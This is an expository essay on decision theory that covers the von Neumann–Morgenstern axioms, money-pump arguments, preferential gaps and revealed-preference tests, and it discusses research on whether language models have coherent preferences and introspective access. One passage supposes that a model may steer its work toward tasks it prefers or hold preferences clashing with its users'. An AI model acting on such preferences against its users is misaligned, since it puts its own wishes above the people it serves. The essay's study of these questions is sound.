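# Coherent preferences: how they are tested, and whether agents know their own

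## What coherent preferences are

Decision theory studies how agents choose and how their preferences ought to fit together. An agent is anything that compares options and picks among them, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. Its preferences are *coherent* when they satisfy a short list of conditions called axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known list in the 1940s. An agent that meets all the conditions chooses as though it were maximizing a single quantity, its expected utility. Its preferences can be coherent even if it doesn't act on the principles it professes.

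### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference is a comparison. The notation A ≿ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B). If both hold, the agent is indifferent (A ~ B). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many economists take a preference to be only a disposition to choose one thing over another, while most philosophers take it to be a judgment that explains the choice.

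Once an agent has ranked a finite list of options, we can form an ordinal utility function by assigning higher numbers to better options. These numbers record only the order of the options, so their averages can't reliably rank gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of two options with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of two options with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble averages 3 and the second 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the ranking of the four options unchanged, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

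To measure how much better one option is than another, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, brought in lotteries. A lottery yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities: pA + (1−p)C yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Suppose an agent ranks three holidays, with A the best and C the worst. What chance of A, with C as the consolation prize, would it accept in place of B for certain? If a small chance will do, B is barely better than C. If the agent holds out for near-certainty, B is almost as good as A. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

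### The four axioms

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | A ≿ B or B ≿ A |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. | If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers. | A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any p above 0 and up to 1 |
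| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. | If A ≿ B ≿ C, then pA + (1−p)C ~ B for some p from 0 to 1 |

Completeness is often doubted, though it looks like the easiest of the four to accept. For an economist who identifies preferences with choices, it holds automatically, because an agent facing two options has to take one of them. If preferences are judgments, the agent may have none between some options. For example, it may be unable to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. It may then have a *preferential gap*, which means that it prefers neither option and would still prefer neither if one were slightly improved. This differs from indifference. Someone indifferent between two jobs would take whichever came with an extra $100 a year, whereas someone torn between law and music might be just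 as torn after the law firm added the $100. Many philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the agent could fill in its gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

Transitivity has critics too. A buyer might compare cars X and Y on speed, Y and Z on safety, and X and Z on looks, and so prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that. John Broome disagrees. He holds that how good a car is cannot depend on which car it is compared with, and that if the comparison does change something about the car, the description of the option should include the change. A more practical defense of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences risks becoming a money pump, accepting a series of trades that leaves it with less than it could have kept for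 free.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a famous puzzle about the independence axiom. In one version, somebody draws one of 100 tickets. The agent can have $2,400 whatever the ticket, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people take the sure $2,400. Then the prize on those last 66 tickets drops to zero under both options, and many people now prefer the gamble. Independence rules out this switch, because in each choice the last 66 tickets pay the same under both options. No utility function fits both choices, because taking the sure money requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and taking the gamble afterwards requires it to be smaller.

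Continuity rules out treating any outcome as so bad that even the smallest chance of it isn't worth taking for a modest gain. Many people think they would never risk their life for $10, however small the risk, yet they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death.

### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if some function u exists such that, for all lotteries L and M, L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Such a function is an *expected-utility representation* of the preferences. The theorem assumes that the lotteries include every mixture of a finite set of outcomes, and that the agent treats a lottery over lotteries as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same final odds.

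The economist Isaiah Andrews stresses the importance of the "if and only if" in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems. Unsurprisingly, an agent that maximizes expected utility obeys the axioms. The converse is more useful, because an observer who knows that an agent's preferences obey the axioms also knows that a utility function fits them, without having to guess the function first. Establishing that they obey the axioms is harder, since the classical axioms cover every conceivable comparison and an experimenter sees only a finite number of choices. Economists have separate conditions for that case, such as the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) for choices from budgets.

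The utility function is unique up to its scale and zero point. If u represents the preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and only functions of this form do. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. An option therefore has no absolute amount of utility, and utilities can't be compared between agents on this basis alone. Two people may rank the same holidays in the same order and accept the same gambles among them, even if one would love the top-ranked holiday and the other would merely tolerate it.

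The agent need not calculate anything. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures. The agent need only act as if it maximized expected utility, and it may not even have that concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leaves open the possibility that a different formula describes the same preferences and is closer to how the agent actually reasons, but it leans toward reading the representation as a guide to the agent's real beliefs and desires. Coherence doesn't guarantee good character either. Andrews points out that an AI system could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

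### A worked example

Since the scale is arbitrary, we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A (otherwise C), so u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

An agent that assigns utility 1 to A, 0.7 to B and 0 to C might be offered a choice between a 40% chance of A and a 50% chance of B, with C otherwise in each case. The first gamble has an expected utility of 0.40 × 1 = 0.40, and the second has 0.50 × 0.7 = 0.35. If the agent is coherent, it must prefer the first.

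The axioms lead to the same answer in steps, which show where a different answer would have come from. B is exactly as good as a 70% chance of A, so by independence a 50% chance of B is as good as a 50% chance of getting that 70% chance, which is a 35% chance of A. A 40% chance of A is better than a 35% chance, again by independence, because the two lotteries differ only in a 5% chance that yields A in one and C in the other. By transitivity, a 40% chance of A is therefore better than a 50% chance of B.

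Suppose the agent picks the 50% chance of B anyway. If it meant both answers, it has violated independence or transitivity, or it doesn't reduce a lottery over lotteries to its final odds. Its preferences may also be incomplete. What looked like indifference at 70% may have been a preferential gap, in which case B has no single utility. Or the measurement may be wrong. The 50% chance of B is the better option for any agent whose u(B) is above 0.8, so if this agent said 70% carelessly and its actual point of indifference was 85%, its preferences are coherent. One odd choice is not enough to show which explanation is correct.

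### Where the probabilities come from

Most real choices, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated probabilities, so Leonard Savage (1954) started from acts instead. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Walking without an umbrella, for example, yields a miserable stroll if it rains and a comfortable one if it doesn't. An agent that would rather bet on rain than on dry weather for the same prize evidently thinks rain more likely, provided that the prize is equally good in either weather and that changing the prize would not reverse the preference. Savage's axioms include both provisos and a close relative of independence. From preferences over acts that satisfy them, he derived a unique probability function for the agent's beliefs and a utility function for its desires. His theory requires the agent to rank even acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields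 a miserable wet stroll in any weather. Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem, avoids this by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire, including propositions about what the agent does. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, each weighted by its probability given that proposition. Preferences can reveal beliefs in this theory too. Suppose p and q are equally desirable, r is more desirable, and no two of them can be true together. An agent that is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" must think p and q equally likely, since otherwise it would prefer whichever option gave r the better chance. But preferences determine beliefs less precisely than in Savage's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree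 even about which of two propositions is more probable.

### Three questions about one agent

An agent's preferences can show in its choices and in its *self-descriptions*, which are its reports about its own preferences, such as how heavily it weighs price against quality. This raises three separate questions: whether its choices are coherent with one another, whether its self-descriptions are coherent with one another, and whether the self-descriptions match the choices.

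An agent's choices and its reports about its preferences can each be coherent and still disagree. For example, a shopper's purchases might all fit a rule that gives price twice the weight of quality, while the shopper consistently and sincerely reports giving quality twice the weight of price. Choices and reports can also agree without being coherent. An agent that reports preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and then chooses that way, describes itself accurately but violates transitivity.

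People who study AI agents have practical reasons to ask these questions. A language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) may steer its work toward tasks it prefers, its preferences may clash with its users', and unstable preferences may leave it open to exploitation, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026). If a model could describe its preferences accurately, people could also check what trade-offs it makes before they rely on it. In medical diagnosis, for instance, they could check how it weighs missed illnesses against false alarms, a trade-off that Yamin, Tang and colleagues study in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026).

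### Kinds of choice, and two treacherous words

A *hypothetical choice* is a choice between described options that has no consequences, such as when a model picks a 10% fall in global poverty over a free kayak. A *consequential choice* affects what the agent itself then has to do or undergo. Wang and colleagues had 20 language models choose between two tasks or questions and then work on the one they picked. They cut the longest tasks off after 300 tokens, a couple of hundred words, but the models didn't know that when they chose. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also had models carry out the task they selected, and in separate sessions collected their reports of how motivated they were. Whether doing a tedious task is bad for a model is an open question, which Wang and colleagues avoid by counting only dispositions to choose.

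Much of this literature uses the terms "stated" and "revealed" preference, but authors use them in incompatible ways. In economics, revealed preferences are those an observer infers from a person's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach relies on the representation theorems. Wang and colleagues call a model's preference revealed only if the model has to carry out the option it picks, so they count a choice between described outcomes as stated.

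Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, distinguish stated from revealed preferences differently. They ask a model whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and treat the answer as its stated preference. Then they tell the model that it controls a self-driving car heading for five pedestrians, ask whether the car should swerve into one other person, and treat that answer as its revealed preference. Wang and colleagues object that the second case is still hypothetical. The objection seems right, though comparing a general principle with a particular verdict is still worth doing, under another name.

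*Mind the Gap* (2026) also takes "revealed" preferences from moral dilemmas, but lets models answer that both actions are equal or that it depends. The study reports how often models give these answers but leaves them out of its rankings, even though they might have indicated a preferential gap. Yamin and colleagues give models written medical cases, ask separately for the probability of illness and for a decision, and estimate the costs that would explain the decisions. They describe the choices as consequential, though nothing happens to a patient or to the model. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), the subjects are people. The "stated" preferences are instructions that a person writes for an AI agent, and the "revealed" ones come from data on that person's choices. A headline about a gap between stated and revealed preferences is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what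 the experimenters asked.

### Introspective access

An agent's self-descriptions can match its choices even if it didn't look inward to find them. A woman may report that price matters a lot to her because she has noticed what she buys, or because price matters to most people. Anyone with her receipts could have reported the same. An agent has *introspective access* if its preferences cause its reports about them, and not only through inferences an outside observer could also make.

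Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a similar condition for language models, which they call privileged access. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply. They also describe a stricter test from Song and colleagues, under which self-reports must be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same resources. For what they call introspection in the strong sense, a model must have privileged access and also represent its own states as states. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the model crosses a threshold. The rule may be reliable, and the internal state directly causes the report, so it could have the causal kind of access. It would still fail their test for introspection because nothing in it monitors the state as such.

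Some writers use "introspection" only for conscious awareness, a usage that Plunkett and colleagues note and set aside in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They tested whether models could report how heavily they weigh each attribute of an option. To keep the models from answering from common sense, the researchers first trained them on choices that followed randomly generated weights, but never showed them the weights.

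## Money-pump arguments and whether incoherence is costly

The axioms describe coherent preferences but give no reason to have them. Money-pump arguments are the best-known attempt to give one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses them to defend all four axioms. For each axiom, he looks for a situation in which an otherwise rational agent that violates it will pay for something it could have kept for free. The agent must know in advance every offer it will get, because even a rational agent can lose money to a trader who knows more.

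### Circular preferences

*Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy, 2014) retells the earliest example, which dates from 1955. A man can become a full professor on $5,000 a year (A), an associate professor on $5,500 (B) or an assistant professor on $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth $500 to him. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up for a title. Suppose he starts with A, and the head of department charges $1 for each swap.

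| He holds | Offer | Why he accepts | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C for $1 | He prefers C to A | $1 |
| C | B for $1 | He prefers B to C | $2 |
| B | A for $1 | He prefers A to B | $3 |

He is back where he started with $3 less, and the head of department can begin again. Each swap makes sense on its own as long as he prefers the new post by more than $1. Gustafsson assumes that every strict preference has some margin like this, so a trader can always find a low enough fee.

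If the man knows all three offers are coming, though, he can reason backward from the last one. Once he held B, he would pay to swap it for A, so accepting B would leave him with A and $3 less than he started with. He would rather keep C and be down only $1, so he accepts the first swap and refuses the second. Since he prefers C to A even at that price, nobody has exploited him.

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. The man holds A again, and the head of department first offers to leave him alone for $1. If he refuses, he is offered B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that too, he is offered C for A. The offers stop after the third, or as soon as he accepts one. He would accept C at the end, so when he is offered B, he is really choosing between B and C, and he would take B. His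 first choice is therefore between keeping A for $1 and ending up with B. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays the dollar, though he could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson also describes a longer version that costs the agent over $1,000,000, but he thinks any payment is enough to show irrationality. (Economists do use the amount a trader could extract, in a "money pump index", to measure how inconsistent a set of choices is.) He does not claim that circular preferences are likely to cost anyone money, and a person who has them might never meet such a trader. In his view, preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into such a payment in even one possible situation, however unlikely.

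The money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, and transitivity requires more than that. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Gustafsson derives a cycle from these preferences by taking a small amount of money off A. The agent should then prefer C to the reduced A, and if the reduction is small enough, it still prefers the reduced A to B. But if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, meaning it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, reducing A needn't make it prefer C. Gustafsson's defense of full transitivity therefore depends on completeness.

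### The Allais choices

Gustafsson also builds a pump for people who make the choices Allais described. His version has larger prizes than the one above:

| Lottery | 1% chance | 10% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. To exploit an agent with these preferences, a trader needs the agent to hold a ticket that yields L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. Before the toss, the trader offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the trader waits for the toss and then offers to swap the resulting lottery for the one the agent prefers, for $2.

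```
Agent holds the ticket (heads: L3, tails: L2)
|
+-- Pays $1: keeps the ticket, no more offers
|
+-- Refuses: the coin lands
    |
    +-- Heads: L4 in exchange for L3 and $2
    |     +-- Accepts: L4 less $2   <- preferred
    |     +-- Refuses: L3
    |
    +-- Tails: L1 in exchange for L2 and $2
          +-- Accepts: L1 less $2   <- preferred
          +-- Refuses: L2
```

If the agent values each swap at more than $2, it will accept whichever one the trader offers, and will then hold L4 after heads and L1 after tails. Overall, this gives it a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same odds as the original ticket. Refusing the opening offer therefore leads to those odds less $2, while accepting it leads to those odds less $1, so the agent accepts and pays the dollar. If it had refused every offer, it would have kept the ticket for free.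 It is therefore a dollar worse off however the coin and the lotteries turn out.

Apart from the margin, the argument's only assumption about the agent's attitude to risk is that, at the same odds, the agent would rather lose $1 than $2, which even a very cautious person can accept. The argument doesn't need completeness either. However, Gustafsson relies on both completeness and transitivity to defend the full independence axiom. He offers what he calls almost a money-pump argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small chance of a better outcome, so the trader keeps the fee and almost never hands anything over.

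### Sticking to a plan

An agent that reasons backward has to predict its own later choices. These predictions depend on an assumption Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that the agent judges each choice node by what it can still reach from there, whatever happened earlier. An agent that rejects this assumption can escape both pumps by planning to refuse every offer and then carrying out the plan, which is known as resolute choice.

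Gustafsson replies that when the man with circular preferences is offered C, he prefers it to A, all things considered. If he turns it down because of his plan, he acts against his own preference. If making the plan changed his preferences, he escaped by giving up the circular ones, which is what the argument was meant to show he should do. He might instead have a separate desire not to become a money pump, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to want this for its own sake, because that gives weight to an opportunity that has already gone. The point about changed preferences is convincing. The objection to the separate desire is more disputable, because it restricts what a rational agent may care about, and Gustafsson acknowledges that purely formal decision theory has no such restriction.

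### The pump against completeness

The person torn between law and music in the earlier example prefers the law job (A) to the same job at $100 less (A-minus), but has a preferential gap between the music job (B) and each of them. If they hold A and somebody offers them B, they have no preference against the swap, so they may accept. If somebody then offers them A-minus in exchange for B, they may accept that too, which would leave them in the law job they started with, at $100 less.

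But they could equally well have stopped at B. A gap permits the agent to accept each bad trade but doesn't require it, as circular preferences do, so a trader can't rely on making money this way.

Being unmoved by a small change doesn't prove that someone's preferences are incomplete. Gustafsson imagines a person who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a trip to Boston that costs $1, but who prefers the free Boston trip to the $1 one. These preferences are complete but not transitive, and the same trades can exploit this person. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such insensitivity does reveal incomplete preferences.

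Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution to *force* a loss on someone with a gap. Under this principle, an agent shouldn't pass up an option if doing so might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers. He then arranges a sequence of four offers for a person who holds the law job at full pay. Accepting any offer ends the sequence.

| Offer | What they get if they accept |
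|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $100 less |
| 2 | Law, $200 less |
| 3 | Music |
| 4 | Music, $100 less |

Suppose the gap is wide enough that none of these pay cuts settles the choice between law and music. At offer 4, they might take the music job at $100 less or keep the law job at full pay. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks leaving them with music at $100 less, and can't lead to anything they prefer to music at full pay, so Precaution requires them to accept it. That makes offer 2 effectively a choice between law at $200 less and music at full pay, and they might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks leaving them with law at $200 less, and can't lead to anything they prefer to law at $100 less. So they accept offer 1 and give up $100 a year, even though they could have kept the law job at full pay.

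The precaution seems unnecessary if the agent can decline the reduced music job at the end. Gustafsson answers that music at full pay is no longer available by then, so they have no reason to reject the reduced version. If they take it, their mistake was refusing offer 3. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent later happens to do, so refusing offer 3 is a mistake even if they would have declined the reduced job. He applies this even to agents who are certain what they will do. This is hard to accept, because it makes refusing the first offer irrational for someone who goes on to refuse all four, never acts against a preference and keeps the best version of the law job for free.

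### Is there a coherence theorem?

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) disputes the claim, often made by people who work on AI safety, that theorems prove an agent must either have an expected-utility representation or be liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

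Thornley reviewed the theorems that people cite. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be certain to lose money on a set of bets, but they constrain its beliefs and not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest. It states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive chance. But it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments don't assume completeness, but they aren't theorems, because their premises are open to dispute.

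Thornley also proposes that agents with gaps never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, the person who gave up the law job at full pay may take music, but may not then go back to law at $100 less. The rule also deals with Gustafsson's four offers. Someone who has refused music at full pay won't take it at $100 less, so they can refuse everything and keep their original job.

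Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against a strict preference if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backward. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. The only other option is Y, and the agent prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y is also worse than A, so turning down A could only lead to something worse, and an agent with foresight would never have done it.

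Gustafsson considers a similar rule, which is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it. He agrees that this rule would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it, but he sees nothing irrational in breaking it. He may be right, but an agent can still avoid losses by following a rule that rationality doesn't require.

In the comments on Thornley's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He would establish transitivity with the money pump for circular preferences. He would establish completeness by taking any two goods the agent couldn't compare and swapping them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle. He expected the agent not to object, since it has no preference between them. The Complete Class Theorem would then apply.

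Thornley replied that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences. An agent following his rule would also refuse any swap that left it with something worse than an option it had turned down. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of an agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's position to pointing at a rock, which can't be dominated because it has no preferences. Another commenter suggested an agent that, unlike a rock, has preferences. It prefers one basket of apples and bananas to another only if the first has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. It may trade apples for bananas, but if it follows Thornley's rule, it never takes a basket worse than one it has turned down.

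### Petersen's choice rule

John Wentworth once argued that an agent could refuse to trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, and also refuse the reverse trade, without doing anything wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), he takes this back and concludes that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) argues that this conclusion is false, and proves that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality.

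Under this rule, the agent compares whole plans. At each choice, it eliminates any plan still open to it that it considers worse than another, and any that it finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Among the remaining plans, it avoids any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. For example, someone who has given up the law job at full pay may now have no preference between music and the law job at $100 less. But returning to law for less pay was a worse plan from the start than keeping the job at full pay, so they choose music.

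Petersen shows that an agent following this rule neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. Its preferences needn't be fully transitive, as long as no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference. The result also covers uncertain outcomes if the agent reasons backward. If the agent instead picks an acceptable plan afresh at each node, the result also requires that the chance of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The rule needs its final step because backward reasoning without it can still lead to a dominated outcome.

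### Does the rule complete the preferences?

A common objection is that an agent following Thornley's rule ends up with complete preferences in practice. After turning down A, it reliably takes B over A-minus, as an agent that preferred B to A-minus would. As it turns down more options, the rule determines more of its later choices.

Thornley says that whether following the rule creates a preference depends on what a preference is. If preferring B to A-minus only means reliably choosing B, then it does. But a preference might also involve being willing to shift probability from A-minus to B when choosing between lotteries, and the rule doesn't require that. The agent also fills a gap only after it has turned down something better than one of the two options, which may never happen for many pairs.

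Petersen compares the agent to a mule with no preference between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. If an agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead, its earlier choices can fill some gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that they can fill only a limited number and that some sets of options always keep their gaps. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the proposal only moves all the completing of preferences to the first step, when the agent picks its plan.

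Both sides are partly right. When outcomes are certain, any single run of the agent ends in an undominated option, and some complete ranking puts that option on top. An observer who saw only that run couldn't tell that the preferences were incomplete. But if the same agent started again with the same offers, it might choose a different option, which an agent with a fixed strict preference between the two wouldn't do.

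Thornley's main claim therefore stands. No theorem he examined shows that an agent without an expected-utility representation must pursue dominated strategies, and an agent with preference gaps can avoid them if it has foresight and remembers what it has refused. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on his and Petersen's work to argue that rational agents need not conform to expected utility theory. But Thornley goes too far when he suggests that, without completeness, money pumps establish nothing about the other axioms. Gustafsson's pumps against cycles and against the Allais choices don't assume completeness. The rule about refused options doesn't help against these pumps, because the agent pays at the first offer, before it has refused anything.

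### The loss as a symptom

Writing about Dutch books, the philosopher David Lewis thought that the agent is irrational because it has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and that the loss only reveals this. He thought the danger of losing money was beside the point because, as Levy quotes him, "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around", and anyone who saw one coming could refuse to deal with him.

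The Allais pump fits this description well. The agent pays to avoid a series of swaps that would give it the same odds it already has, because it values those odds differently when they come in two stages. For circular preferences, Gustafsson suggested a version without trades. If the man in the 1955 example is offered all three posts at once, he will prefer another post to whichever one he picks.

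Levy isn't convinced, because preferences between pairs don't settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. He borrows an example from Broome. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. If he could do any of the three, he might happily choose Rome. Broome recommends including in an option's description whatever the comparison changes about it. Staying at home when he could go mountaineering is then a different option from staying at home when he could visit Rome, so Maurice's preferences aren't circular. But if any difference in the alternatives counted as a difference in the option, nobody could ever have circular preferences, and a requirement to avoid them would rule nothing out. Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes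 as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them.

Lewis's diagnosis doesn't obviously apply to a preferential gap. Someone torn between law and music hasn't put the two jobs on a common scale, which is different from valuing the same job in two contradictory ways.

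## How coherence is tested on a finite set of choices

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every lottery over the agent's outcomes. Even three outcomes give infinitely many lotteries, and independence applies to every pair of them, mixed with any third lottery in any proportion. An experimenter can ask a person for a few hundred choices, or a language model for a few million, so an experiment can test only some of these cases.

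Continuity is even harder to test, because no finite set of choices can violate it. Suppose an agent would refuse any risk of death, however small, in exchange for $10. It refuses a one-in-a-million chance, then a one-in-a-billion chance, and the experimenter stops there. An expected utility maximizer would also refuse both offers if it considered death more than a billion times as bad as gaining $10 is good. Andrews notes that continuity conditions have no content for finite collections of options.

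Economists who work on revealed preference ask whether *any* utility function could have produced the choices they observed. Andrews brings together three theorems that answer this kind of question exactly for stated probabilities, purchases and choices under uncertainty. If the data meet the theorem's condition, some probability function or utility function fits them. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer to any of the questions. But passing shows only that the agent's choices so far are coherent, and its next choice might conflict with them.

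### Stated probabilities

Bruno de Finetti's theorem applies to an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. A bettor may bet for or against either event at the agent's odds. With a stake of b on an event to which the agent assigns probability p, the bettor wins b × (1 − p) if the event happens and loses b × p if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event.

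The bettor stakes 50 cents against rain and 50 cents against no rain. If it rains, the bettor loses 20 cents on one bet and wins 25 on the other. If it stays dry, the bettor wins 30 cents and loses 25. Either way the agent loses 5 cents, so this is a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability function agrees with all of them.

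To measure how incoherent the probabilities are, Andrews looks for the bettor's best guaranteed profit:

L(p) = the maximum over stakes b₁, …, bₙ of the minimum over states of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. Without the limit on total stakes, the bettor could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. The problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. In the rain example L is 0.05, which is also the smallest correction that would work. Lowering both probabilities by 5 points gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%.

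The test does not compare the agent's probabilities with the actual weather, so an agent in a rainforest would pass even if every day it assigned a 1% chance to rain and a 99% chance to no rain.

### Choices from budgets

Sydney Afriat's theorem (1967) concerns an agent that spends a budget at given prices. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days:

| Day | Price of rice, beans | Bags it buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's purchase |
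|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1, $2 | 2 rice, 4 beans | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2, $1 | 4 rice, 2 beans | $10 | $8 |

On each day the agent could have bought the other day's bundle and had $2 left over, so it seems to prefer each bundle to the other.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out this kind of conflict. A bundle x is *directly revealed preferred* to y if the agent bought x when y cost no more. It is *revealed preferred* to y if a chain of such comparisons leads from x to y. GARP requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, the agent never bought y when x was strictly cheaper. Limiting the rule to strictly cheaper bundles allows the agent to be indifferent between bundles that cost the same.

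Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if we can find a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t:

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

Here xₜ is the bundle the agent bought at prices pₜ, uₜ is its utility, and λₜ is roughly the utility one more dollar would have given the agent at the time. If bundle s cost $2 less than the one the agent bought, its utility must be lower by at least 2λₜ. In the example, Monday's purchase requires Tuesday's bundle to have a utility at least 2λ lower than Monday's, and Tuesday's purchase requires the reverse, so no numbers can satisfy both.

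Suppose the agent had instead bought 4 rice and 3 beans on Monday, and 3 rice and 4 beans on Tuesday. Each bundle would have cost $11 on the other day, so the purchases wouldn't conflict. Setting both utilities to 0 and both λs to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and Afriat's method turns these numbers into a utility function. The function assigns each bundle its cost on Monday or Tuesday, whichever is lower, and both purchases maximize it.

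Many other utility functions would fit the choices too, including ones that rank some baskets differently, so passing the test doesn't show which function is the agent's. The theorem also assumes that for any basket there is a slightly different one the agent would like better. Without this assumption, any purchases would fit, because the agent could be indifferent to everything.

GARP tests only part of coherence. Choices between bundles of rice and beans involve no lotteries, so they can't violate the independence axiom. Passing the test shows only that some utility function fits the agent's choices, not that the agent maximizes expected utility.

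### Beliefs and utility together

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, give a condition that does test expected utility, for an agent that has to form its own beliefs. The agent buys claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world. Here is an example with two purchases:

| Tokens to spend | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Payoff it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | $4 if it rains, $2 if dry |
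| 12 | 1 | 1 | $5 if it rains, $7 if dry |

These purchases satisfy GARP. The agent couldn't have afforded the $5 and $7 bundle at the earlier prices, when it would have cost 17 tokens, so it never turned that bundle down. But no belief about the weather can explain both purchases if the agent is risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar is worth no more to it when it has more money. It bought more rain claims than dry ones when rain claims cost twice as much, so it must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. But it bought more dry claims when the prices were equal, so it must also think rain no more likely than dry weather.

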